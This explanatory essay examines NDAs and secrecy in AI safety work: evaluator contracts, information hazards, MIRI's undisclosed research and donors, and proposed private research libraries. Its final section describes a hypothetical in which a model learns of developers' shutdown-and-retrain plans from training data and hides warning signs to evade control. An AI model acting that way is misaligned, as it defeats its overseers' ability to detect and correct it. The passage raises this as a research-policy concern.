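# Paying for access to AI safety information under non-disclosure agreements

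## What is being bought, and what a non-disclosure agreement does

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which someone receives information and promises not to pass it on. Businesses have long used NDAs when showing a design to a manufacturer or a plan to an investor. NDAs now also govern access to much of the evidence about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI): test results on unreleased models, records of incidents inside AI companies, the methods those companies use to monitor their own systems, and some research by nonprofits. Most people who sign give something up in return for access. They include company staff, contractors, members of closed research groups, and outside evaluators, meaning organisations that test or review a company's models or practices without being part of it.

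AI safety knowledge does the most good when everyone who builds or oversees AI has it, so secrecy limits its benefit. If one company explains how a safeguard failed, others can avoid the same failure. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), sharing helps developers learn faster from incidents, stop duplicating each other's work and raise the minimum standard across the industry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for information sharing even among competitors where the risk requires it, arguing that coalitions usually handle global risks better than single companies or countries do.

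According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers still keep private much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that arose during development and their models' results on internal tests, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security. Disclosure is not clearly increasing, either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies on how much they disclose. Among the six companies covered in all three editions of the index, the two that scored highest in 2023 scored lowest in 2025. Makers of self-driving cars behave similarly. In interviews for *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), people in that industry described safety knowledge as private knowledge that gives their companies a competitive edge.

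### A shared resource and a closed one

*Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (Hess and Ostrom, 2007) sorts goods by two properties: whether one person's use leaves less for others, and how hard it is to keep people out. A doughnut is a private good, since eating it uses it up and the shop can easily refuse to hand it over. Useful knowledge is a public good, because my use of a theorem takes nothing from yours and I can hardly stop you using it once you have heard it. A journal subscription is a toll or club good, because reading the journal doesn't use it up but the publisher can shut out anyone who hasn't paid. An NDA turns a safety finding into a club good, because the finding can still be shared without being used up, but the contract provides a way to exclude people.

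The alternative is a knowledge commons, the body of results, data and methods that anyone in a field may read, check and build on. Hess and Ostrom use "commons" more broadly, for any resource that a group shares and that is prone to problems such as free riding (taking the benefit without contributing), and they warn against equating a commons with open access. The groups that managed fisheries or irrigation systems well over long periods usually had clear rules about who belonged, so limiting access does not necessarily do damage. But a fishery needs limits because every catch leaves fewer fish, and using a safety result does not deplete it. Restricting access to safety results therefore needs a different justification. The two offered are that free circulation would cause harm and that nobody would pay for the work if everyone could have the results for free.

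### The parts of the contract

Every NDA has to define what is confidential. The UK government's guide *Non-disclosure agreements* (2015) describes a narrow definition that covers only recorded material marked "confidential" and a wide one that also covers whatever people say in meetings. The choice matters a great deal to evaluators working inside an AI company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that they may overhear conversations or see systems outside the scope of their review. A wide definition would require them to keep that information confidential too.

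The agreement also states the purpose for which the information may be used. The UK guide advises the owner to define this purpose as precisely as possible, since the owner can widen it later but cannot narrow it. For an evaluator, the purpose might be to assess one model. Depending on the wording, the evaluator could breach the agreement by using what they learned to design a better test for another company's model.

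NDAs commonly last three or five years, though some secrets are protected indefinitely. IP Australia's *Non-disclosure agreements* gives the example of the Coca-Cola recipe, which its owner has protected for well over a century, partly with NDAs. Several generations of AI models can be released and replaced in three years, so by the time a finding about one of them can be shared, it may be only of historical interest. Once the information becomes public by any route, the owner can no longer enforce the agreement.

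Evaluators, unlike investors reading a business plan, want to publish, so their contracts also need terms for review before publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a strict version, in which the contract can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since set out three levels of access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, evaluators at the first level need approval to publish, while those at the other two can publish without it, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer see the report before publication and have a narrow right to remove sensitive passages, while the evaluator keeps control of everything else. They also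 mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings are published. Such a clause could undo the other terms, since a developer could withdraw as soon as the findings turned bad.

An NDA is backed by the threat of a lawsuit, which is weaker than it looks. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) explains that an NDA works only after a breach. The owner must notice the leak, gather evidence, go to court and show harm, and misuse of an idea is hard to prove. The paper proposes replacing the promise with secure hardware. In practice, careful signatories do most of the enforcing themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename even when both people in the conversation know which model it is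 (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

### Three promises that go by similar names

Non-disclosure agreements differ greatly in what the signatory gives up. The mildest kind covers specific information, such as the test scores of one model before release. The signatory can still discuss anything learned elsewhere, including the company's failings.

An NDA harms the public more if it also keeps its own existence secret, because readers who don't know that an evaluator is under contract may take its silence for reassurance instead of discounting it. There can be a decent reason to hide an arrangement for a while, since news that an evaluator is testing a model gives away a release schedule. METR warns its staff that even confirming that they lack access to something reveals information by exclusion. Concealment becomes a problem when it outlasts the reason for it. *Audit Cards*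 (2025) recommends that evaluators disclose their contractual limits and financial ties to the company, because restrictive NDAs might keep critical findings from readers. Evaluators can't make those disclosures if they must deny that the contract exists.

A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of a party whether or not the criticism uses secret information. Until the practice became public in 2024, OpenAI made departing employees choose between signing one and risking their vested equity (Engadget, *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*). Such a contract protects a reputation. It doesn't affect whether dangerous knowledge spreads, and the usual arguments for confidentiality don't apply to it.

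The categories overlap when an ordinary NDA is broad enough. In June 2024 current and former staff of AI companies wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them voicing concerns to anyone but the companies, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024). A broad agreement can also act like a non-compete clause, because someone who may not use anything they know has little to offer a new employer. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), which treats NDAs as a way of disclosing to a limited audience, cites work by the legal scholars Hrdy and Seaman on such agreements.

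### What people pay

Money is only part of the price, and often the smaller part.

- Members of a closed group or an industry body may pay a fee to belong.
- Donors may fund research that they cannot read, or fund the evaluators who go in. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes philanthropy as having filled the gap so far, unpredictably and with too little money.
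- Contract money can run in either direction. When the developer pays the evaluator, the evaluator gets both access and a client, and *Audit Cards* warns of pressure to produce favourable results.
- Labour, some of it unpaid, is a large item. METR's first review inside Anthropic took one staff member three weeks. Charnock and colleagues expect the burden to fall harder on evaluators than on developers, because few organisations are qualified and each review takes staff away from other tests and research.
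- Signatories give up some freedom to publish and to speak. METR tells its staff to base any comment on an AI developer on public information alone, and to avoid blanket statements such as that no company has a model close to a given ability.
- Some may give up freedom to change employer. Charnock and colleagues suggest "cooling-off" periods before an evaluator can join a developer's competitor, and Reuters reported in October 2026 that the parties were discussing a ban on working inside two companies at once.

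Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators with privileged access know "that it comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. The restriction on general statements shows that evaluators can end up withholding more than the secret itself. A METR researcher who keeps quiet about the state of the field to protect one company's test scores is also withholding an opinion that the public would probably like to hear.

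People usually pay for admission, a relationship, or the chance to look, and rarely buy a known safety finding for a stated price.

### Why findings are seldom sold

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the standard explanation of why information is hard to sell. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes a fundamental paradox in buying information: "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information". By then, the purchaser already has it for free.

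Stephenson and colleagues describe the seller's side with a small model, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose a finding is worth 10 if a buyer uses it and 4 if the seller exploits it alone, and the seller asks for 6. If the seller reveals the finding first, the buyer gains 4 by paying and 10 by using it without paying, so the buyer doesn't pay. The seller foresees this, so reveals nothing and gets 4 by exploiting the finding alone. The buyer gets nothing, and 6 of possible value is lost.

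An NDA solves part of this problem. It makes taking the information without paying a breach of contract, so the seller can reveal it more safely. It doesn't help the buyer, who must sign before knowing what the information is and is bound even if it turns out to be worthless or something they had already worked out. Arrow suggested that buyers rely on the average value of similar information in the past. A donor to a secretive research group has to decide in roughly the same way, based on the group's reputation.

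The paradox applies less to safety research than to inventions, though, because it arises when a seller wants revenue from the information itself. A nonprofit that wants its finding used can publish it, and a developer that keeps a finding private usually wants to keep a lead over its rivals or prevent misuse, not to sell the finding. Arrow also saw a tension that no contract removes. Passing on information costs almost nothing, so the best use of an existing finding is to give it to everyone for free, but that gives a company no incentive to produce the next one.

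### Harm from true information

Access to information may also be restricted because the information is dangerous. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. He distinguished several forms, including data hazards, which lie in specific details such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea from which a capable person can work out the details; sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a fact that was already public and thereby shows an attacker where to look. Bostrom added that clumsy suppression often backfires, since people infer that a guarded secret must be valuable.

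Bostrom said he did not try to weigh the harms in his typology of information hazards against the benefits of openness, so the typology cannot settle whether any given result should stay private. It does help distinguish two motives for secrecy, protecting the public from something like a weapon recipe and protecting a company from its competitors. Bostrom listed the loss of intellectual property to a rival as a separate hazard, a risk to one firm's competitive position, and mentioned NDAs as a tool in that context. The same NDA can serve either motive, and its wording often won't show which. According to Reuters, what AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

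Few people who work on evaluations want everything published. According to a summary by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its Canadian counterpart has argued for combining maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold ways to get round a model's safeguards and details that bear on weapons or cyberattacks. UK AISI also reports that the institutes' international network discussed what to share and left the question open. People in computer security have had longer to consider it, but *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes their debate about when disclosure is worth the risk as far from settled.

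### Two questions and a test

People who argue about NDAs in AI safety tend to treat whether a restriction on information is justified and whether signing an NDA to get that information is justified as one question, but the answers can differ. An evaluator may have good reason to sign for information that should have been public all along, because even without being able to publish it, the evaluator can at least find the faults. A sound reason for guarding a result on biological weapons does not justify adding a ban on criticism. Whether signing is justified depends on what a particular signatory gives up and can do with the access.

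Let H be the harm that free circulation of a finding would cause. Let q be the share of H that restriction really prevents, after leaks and independent rediscovery. Let B be the safety benefit that outsiders lose when they cannot use the finding. Publishing yields B − H. Restricting yields −(1 − q)H, because the rest of the harm arrives anyway. What insiders gain from the finding is the same in both cases and drops out. Restriction is the better choice when −(1 − q)H is greater than B − H, which simplifies to

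qH > B.

Take H = 100, q = 0.2 and B = 30. These figures, like all those in the table, are invented.

| Policy | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secrecy | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Six-month delay, then publication | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| Permanent secrecy, with some evaluators admitted under NDA | 18 | 15 | +3 |

Permanent secrecy fails even though the finding is dangerous, because it prevents only a fifth of the harm. The six-month delay passes. Keeping the finding secret after the sixth month prevents another 10 of harm but loses 25 of benefit, so each extension needs its own justification. In the last row, giving evaluators access restores half of the lost benefit but lets a little more leak. That is the best argument for NDAs as a middle course, though on these numbers the plain six-month delay still does better.

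Most of the disagreement in real cases will be about q. Arrow gave two reasons to expect q to be low. Using information productively tends to reveal it, and staff take it with them when they change firms. q should be higher for a data hazard, where an attacker needs the exact details, than for an idea hazard, where a hint is enough. H has to exclude the company's own commercial losses, or the test only shows what is good for the company. Those losses may still affect whether anyone funds the next piece of research, which is Arrow's incentive problem, but the test doesn't cover this because it assumes the finding has already been made.

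B is easy to underestimate because it includes errors that outside readers would have caught, which nobody can list in advance. The holder of the information usually makes the estimates, and knows more than anyone else about H and q but bears little of B. An outsider who wants to check the estimates usually has to sign an NDA first.

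## MIRI's secret research: donors who pay for work they cannot read

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In November 2018 MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first AI research group to stop publishing all its findings openly.

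Ordinary donors paid for MIRI's secret research without seeing it. The main way to read it was to take a job at MIRI, and for the projects its leaders found most exciting, that meant living in Berkeley.

Much of the secret work belonged to a programme that MIRI started in 2017. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to reduce its errors, and even their developers struggle to understand how the finished systems work. MIRI wanted a different foundation for AI that would be transparent from the start. It called its broader aim "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense.

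### The case for secrecy

Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained the policy in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. He said he was describing how he thought about the decision, not making an argument that should persuade every rational person.

Soares's main worry was that insights about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how large the error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but never faster, and if MIRI's ideas were like that, he thought MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability. Soares thought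 nobody could tell in advance which kind of idea MIRI had, since the consequences might take five or ten years to appear. He concluded that MIRI should delay releases, perhaps for a very long time.

He accepted that this matters less if very powerful AI is close, because existing methods would then produce it before MIRI's ideas had any influence. MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if it was close.

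Soares also argued that secrecy helps researchers think. He and many others at MIRI had noticed themselves flinching from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet worked through. Researchers who look only for ideas that are fine to share with everybody have to skip the many that are "only probably safe", which may include the best ones. At MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside, people reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. Under the new policy, researchers could tell colleagues about an idea first and check its dangers before publishing it. Soares thought this helped even when the fears turned out to be silly.

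This argument holds even if the research isn't dangerous, as long as researchers worry that it might be. But the evidence for it is weak. It consists of reports from people at the organisation that wanted the policy. The closed retreats also gave researchers a few days away with colleagues, which may explain some of what Soares credited to secrecy. In 2020 MIRI itself observed that small research retreats often produce unusually good conversations, and attributed much of this to their novelty and fixed length.

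Soares also cited the time it would take to explain the research. Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Soares thought MIRI was at the notebook stage. Machine learning researchers had little use for its half-formed ideas, and people who had read its papers often misunderstood why MIRI had done the work. He preferred to wait until the ideas were clearer before explaining them. He added that researchers concentrate better when they aren't wondering how their work looks to others, though he didn't consider this a major reason on its own.

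The Faraday example also counts against Soares's argument. Soares himself says that Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday's work, which would have been impossible if Faraday had kept it private. The effort of writing a polished paper is a good reason not to write one, but it doesn't explain why an interested outsider shouldn't see the rough notes.

Finally, MIRI could release a result later but could not make a published one secret again. Waiting would let it choose which findings to develop and whether to share them with the public or only with other careful groups. Soares acknowledged that waiting also leaves others less time to build on a result, and that they may spend years finding it themselves in the meantime.

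### The costs Soares expected

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try working with them.
- Researchers elsewhere would progress more slowly without its insights.
- Visitors and outside scholars could give less useful feedback.
- Donors would struggle to know whether the work deserved support.
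- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relations with other people.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would try to offset the damage to recruitment, and he wasn't very worried about slowing researchers elsewhere. He expected MIRI to suffer the rest more or less in full. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and it could accept them now partly because money had become less scarce. He still predicted a significant net gain in speed.

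The recruitment problem turned out to be manageable. At the end of 2017, MIRI set out to hire about ten researchers in two years. By December 2019 it had added eight, with a ninth due in February (MIRI, 2019). It found most of them through workshops where it paid all the participants' expenses, so it was partly spending money to reach people who might once have found it through its published papers.

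### Giving on trust

MIRI opened its yearly fundraiser a few days after announcing the policy. The campaign raised $951,817 from 348 donors in five weeks, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019). That was above the main target of $500,000 but short of a second target of $1.2 million.

Donors did have some information. In its appeal, MIRI (2018) projected a budget of about $4.8 million for the next year, up from $3.5 million, and described its new hires and the eight workshops it had run for computer scientists. It also linked to what it described as relatively small results from Agent Foundations, its older and more public line of theoretical research. Donors could look at past work such as logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. All this helped them judge whether MIRI's staff were able and whether it spent money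 sensibly, but was very little help in judging whether the 2017 programme was working.

The fundraisers on either side of the announcement look like evidence that secrecy drove donors away:

| Fundraiser | Raised | Donors | Average per donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2,504,625 | 358 | about $7,000 |
| 2018 | $951,817 | 348 | about $2,700 |
| 2019 | $601,120 | more than 259 | at most about $2,300 |

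The 2017 figures come from MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) and the 2019 figures from its *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*. The number of donors hardly changed between 2017 and 2018, but the average gift fell steeply. Cryptocurrency prices had dropped sharply in the meantime, and each year's total depended heavily on one to four large donors. About 37% of the 2018 money came from matching schemes, in which a company or wealthy sponsor adds to other people's gifts. Without the matching money, the 2018 total was about $600,000, roughly the same as the full 2019 total.

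MIRI named nondisclosure as one of eight plausible reasons for missing its $1 million goal in 2019, and said it didn't know how much each had contributed. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy or lacked the information to compare MIRI with other charities. Their statements are stronger evidence than the fundraising totals that secrecy deterred some people, but they don't show how much money MIRI lost as a result.

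Those donors could not judge the research by whether it led to publications. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donor starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a research programme is going well. In an open organisation, a programme that is going well might have an 80% chance of publishing something impressive within two years, against 20% for one that is going badly. If nothing appears, the donor's estimate should fall to about 10%. In a secretive organisation, neither kind of programme publishes, so the estimate stays at 30% unless the organisation volunteers news of its progress. But if every donor refused to fund research they couldn't read, researchers with a dangerous result would have to publish it to get funding.

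A large funder could inspect the work, and smaller donors could follow its lead. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that supported many AI safety groups, was a suitable candidate. In 2020 MIRI announced a two-year grant of $7,703,750 from Open Philanthropy, its largest at the time. Together with an earlier grant, this covered about 60% of MIRI's expected budget for 2020 and 2021.

The grant was a weaker endorsement than its size suggests. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that a small committee of staff and outside advisers read material submitted by several organisations, discussed it, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes. It admits on the same page that it was not providing the oversight and vetting it would ideally like, and that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations went deeper than they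 did. It published only a few sentences about the MIRI grant, citing the committee's votes and its own earlier reasoning. A small donor who took the grant as a sign that somebody had checked the secret research was probably assuming too much.

MIRI's total funding still held up. Its spending rose from about $3.5 million in 2018 to more than $7.4 million in 2020, partly because of the pandemic, and Open Philanthropy supplied roughly two-thirds of MIRI's reported support for 2020. An organisation with one very large backer willing to act on limited information could fund secret research. A new group without MIRI's reputation would probably have found this much harder.

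### How the research turned out

In late 2019 Soares reported that progress was slower than expected but steady. He felt less confused each week and expected exciting results "reasonably soon". A year later he wrote that the project had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares said he didn't know whether to blame mistakes in execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. The work was also moving too slowly for the time he thought remained. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others turned to new experiments. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter.

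MIRI deserves credit for admitting that the programme had failed. Nobody outside MIRI could have proved it, and MIRI could easily have written another optimistic report. But the admission included no technical account of what the researchers had tried.

MIRI still published other work. In 2019 its researchers helped write *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, on how a trained system might come to pursue goals of its own. In 2020 they published Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner considers. MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. In 2018 Soares said that, while working mainly on the new programme, he had solved the original version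 of a problem about agents that build other agents. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". MIRI's lists of its main publications for 2019 and 2020 don't include it.

When MIRI announced the policy, Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that it would produce useful data about its consequences. The data are poor because outsiders can't examine the experiment. The failure is some evidence against Soares's prediction of faster progress, since he gave slowness as one reason for stopping. It isn't decisive, because ambitious research often fails and nobody knows how an open version would have gone. Outside readers might have found a flaw in the theory, if there was one, before MIRI had spent three years on it, but they might also have misunderstood it, as Soares would have expected.

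The claim about freer thinking is largely unaffected, because people can think freely and still not find what they are looking for. Testing it would require comparing similar groups that differ only in whether they expect to publish, and MIRI had no such comparison.

The outcome also did not test the fear that alignment insights would speed up AI, because if the programme produced no important insight, there may have been nothing dangerous to leak. By Soares's reasoning, the danger should have shrunk since then, because companies have built far more capable systems with gradient descent and without MIRI's alternative. The case for releasing the old work now looks better than in 2018, at least for the parts MIRI no longer uses. Even a description of dead ends would save other researchers some time.

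### The argument with donors in 2025

In 2023 MIRI put policy and communication ahead of research. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and they found that the public and politicians took warnings about AI more seriously than they had expected. MIRI's next fundraiser, in 2025, brought in about $1.8 million directly and $3.4 million with matching. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* describes this as the strongest result in MIRI's history. Donors could now read a book and published work on AI governance, but public concern about AI had grown too, so the result is weak evidence of how much money secrecy had cost MIRI.

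The complaint came up again in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*. One reader wrote that withholding most of its work might be reasonable for an organisation seeking large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public. The reader asked for a list of outputs and budgets, and suggested that for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still give the hours spent, the general type of project, whether it was still running and any effect it had had.

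Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that MIRI kept its research closed for fear of speeding up AI, but that this fear did not explain the missing lists. He said MIRI wanted to be free to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail. He thought donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less. Another reader pointed out that other charities also change course often and still answer questions about which projects succeeded, which failed and what they cost.

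Sabien then gave his personal view of MIRI's record. He considered the public Agent Foundations work a clear success. He thought a large research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". This push may have been the last phase of the 2017 programme or a successor to it. He couldn't offer comparisons to help outsiders judge future projects, because MIRI intended to try things unlike anything it had done before.

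His answer fairly describes a high-risk charity, which some donors want to support. But it doesn't explain why MIRI couldn't publish how many hours and how much money it spent on an abandoned project. Those figures would reveal little or nothing about how to build a more powerful AI, and they would show donors how much MIRI had invested in an idea before giving it up.

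## Proposals for a private library of alignment research

In 2022 and 2023 two researchers proposed alternatives to MIRI's practice of sharing secret research only with its staff, but nobody built either one. Outsiders would have signed a contract to get access, so that people at different organisations, or at none, could share alignment work that seemed too risky to publish.

### Anyone may submit, few may read

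Both proposals grew out of the worry behind MIRI's policy, that alignment work can also help capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (2022), by the pseudonymous independent researcher porby, gives the example of someone planning an alignment project that draws on an obscure subfield. The subfield's papers are public, but few people who build powerful AI seem to know them. This person can't find any alignment work on the topic, perhaps because nobody has done any, the search missed it, or others have kept their work private. Asking on a public forum would draw attention to the papers, a risk Bostrom called an attention hazard. Someone with trusted friends in the field could ask them privately, but a newcomer has nobody to ask.

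Porby proposed a central hub, independent of any lab. Anyone could submit a question, paper, dataset or code, but each reader would need explicit approval, and only a handful of people would see the most sensitive items. Readers would sign contracts, partly because large organisations would want a strong legal guarantee before sharing anything. Some readers might also be barred from particular files because they worked for a competitor.

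The researcher in the example would submit a plan but still be unable to see anyone else's. Someone with reading rights would have to notice the plan, find any similar project and offer advice without revealing too much. Readers' time was therefore a large part of what the library would require.

Porby accepted that a safe place for risky work might encourage more of it. But he expected the extra work to come mostly from people who had avoided such topics out of caution, and he thought some important alignment advances might depend on it. He wanted only decent commercial security, because he reasoned that anyone after these ideas could more easily hire a senior person from a leading AI company than send spies.

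### Membership without a job

In January 2023 Roman Leventov, another AI safety researcher, suggested a simpler arrangement in which a safety lab, or a group of labs, would open its internal workspace of documents, chat and shared files to outside researchers. The lab would neither pay nor supervise them. Leventov thought it would gain something like a larger research team for the cost of some legal and IT support.

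A member would give up:

- the right to pass on what they read, under an NDA;
- the freedom to work for competitors, under a non-compete agreement (Leventov didn't say how long this would last or who would count as a competitor);
- some of the freedom to publish, and with it a good way of winning grants and jobs;
- a salary for work that might benefit the lab.

In return, the member would see unpublished results, avoid repeating other people's projects, meet possible collaborators and still choose their own topics. They could also join from abroad, which mattered to Leventov because American work visas took a long time to get.

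Members would give up a lot by making these promises, and unlike employees who make the same ones, they wouldn't be paid for it. They also might not get the information they most needed. Leventov worried that outsiders were studying outdated models because leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. But he conceded that a company with a major new design would guard it so closely that safety labs wouldn't hear of it either.

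He also saw that few people might join. Academics need to publish, which leaves independent researchers. He suspected that some of them worked alone because they were less committed or less able. Each new member would increase the risk of a leak. He thought a consortium of labs would reduce both problems.

### Why nobody built them

Porby consulted roughly a dozen people in the field. They thought the library might be useful if it became widely used, but it didn't solve a problem that any of them actually had. None was enthusiastic about helping to run it. Few people had the knowledge and trustworthiness for the job, and those few were busy, so somebody would have to pay them to coordinate research instead of doing it, which Porby found questionable. He also came to expect staff at large organisations to submit only what they would publish anyway, which would leave the library without much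 of the material that justified building it.

Porby feared that the contracts might also lead companies doing capabilities research to regard readers as legally "tainted". A company that employed a reader and later developed a method resembling something in the library might face a claim that the reader had brought the idea with them. Anyone who worked at one of these companies, or hoped to, therefore had a reason to avoid the library.

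Leventov replied that the field had a collective problem, which asking individuals about their own problems would not reveal. He had a point, because the value of membership can depend on how many others join. Suppose, with invented numbers, that membership takes each researcher 20 hours a year and that every other member saves them one hour of duplicated work. Each member would then lose 16 hours a year in a library of five but gain 29 in a library of fifty. Researchers asked about a library with no members would sensibly be unenthusiastic, even if one with many members would help them all.

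But this doesn't show that fifty people would join, or that they would submit anything worth reading. Leventov's evidence of demand was three people frustrated enough to write posts, some favourable comments and a private conversation. His shared workspace avoided the need for go-betweens because members could look things up for themselves, but its drawback was that every member could read everything.

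Each new member makes a private library more useful but also raises the chance of a leak. *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), from the AI safety startup Conjecture, calculates that if 30 people each have a 99% chance of keeping the company's secrets, there is a 74% chance that all of them do. At 95% each, the chance falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. The calculation assumes that each person's reliability is independent of everyone else's. On the same assumption, a library with 100 readers who are each 99% reliable has only a 37% chance of keeping its secrets.

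### Conjecture's rules for hazardous information

Conjecture divided its research into compartments. Only people named on a written list may know about a secret project. Private information may be shared with looser groups, including other organisations, and public information with anyone. Chief executive Connor Leahy, the sole coordinator, has access to everything. Conjecture asks staff to sign NDAs and says it will dismiss anyone who leaks on purpose, including its leaders.

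Unlike many company NDAs, the policy covers only information that could speed up AI capabilities, and explicitly excludes matters that would merely embarrass Conjecture or hurt its reputation. Covered information can still be published if everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree.

Within its scope, though, the policy strongly favours secrecy. Any new technical project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret. Staff may not even reveal that Conjecture is interested in a published technique for training AI faster. If someone asks directly, staff should admit to keeping secrets, but Conjecture also advises them not to hint that hazardous information exists. Employees could find it hard to follow both instructions in an ordinary conversation.

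Conjecture's employees socialised mostly with colleagues and talked a lot about work. Conjecture recognised that secrecy might also isolate people who couldn't discuss their work, and that isolated people are more likely to leak. It considered letting a trusted friend know the outline of a secret project for emotional support. It also said it should lean against employing people who struggle to keep secrets.

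Readers of the policy saw problems with its rules for release. Everyone who knows a secret must agree to share it, so the most widely known secrets become the hardest to release. Decisions expected to take days could take months if outsiders are consulted. A chief executive who is the only person who knows everything has nobody to discuss the whole strategy with. These problems would probably all be worse in a library shared between organisations, because its members would have different employers.

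### The call to stop publishing

Leake (2024) called for much more secrecy in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, a post on LessWrong, a forum used by many alignment researchers. Leake argued that far more people and money go into making AI powerful than into aligning it, so an idea released to everyone will usually help the first effort more. Leake applied this even to ideas that were already public, because of attention hazards. Leake wanted researchers to share ideas only with trusted colleagues and otherwise keep them to themselves, but admitted that no infrastructure for such sharing existed.

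Most people who replied disagreed. Some said that AI developers hear far more suggestions than they can test, and ignore most that come without experiments or a respected name. Knowing which ideas work is more valuable, and a safety researcher is unlikely to find that out by accident. This argument is reassuring about the average developer, but less so about a rare pioneer who is missing one piece of theory and is willing to search obscure papers for it.

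One critic roughly estimated the trade-off, assuming that more than ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety and that both groups are equally able. On these assumptions, capabilities research would speed up by less than 10% if all the safety researchers switched to it, while safety research would slow by 50% if they stopped publishing and this halved their productivity. Another reader cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model using people's judgements of its answers, as a counterexample. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and it helped OpenAI turn an erratic text predictor into a popular product. The critic doubted that the method had mattered that much. If a few safety ideas do have effects on that scale, the number of researchers is a poor guide to the danger of publishing.

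Leake's rule asks whether an idea helps capabilities more than alignment. It leaves out how much of the harm silence would really prevent.

The critics also thought that people who are afraid to say things become afraid to think about them. Soares had claimed the opposite, that secrecy freed MIRI's researchers to consider risky ideas. Both could be right, because MIRI's researchers could still talk to each other. A lone researcher who follows Leake's advice has nobody to correct their mistakes and nothing to show an employer.

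Some readers suggested new versions of the private library. One would log everyone who opened a post and freeze the accounts of people who read unusually many. Another would encrypt each post for named recipients. Other readers pointed out that users can take screenshots and that people lose their encryption keys.

### Safety research as training data

AI companies train their models on internet text, which includes research on how to control AI. In 2022, Peter Park warned that a model could use this research to evade control. For example, if developers planned to shut down and retrain any model that showed a certain warning sign, a model with goals they would reject could learn of the plan from its training data and hide the sign. Park compared this to rock-paper-scissors, where a fixed plan loses once the opponent knows it. He wanted researchers to keep sensitive work off the internet and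 use the internet mainly for recruitment and advocacy.

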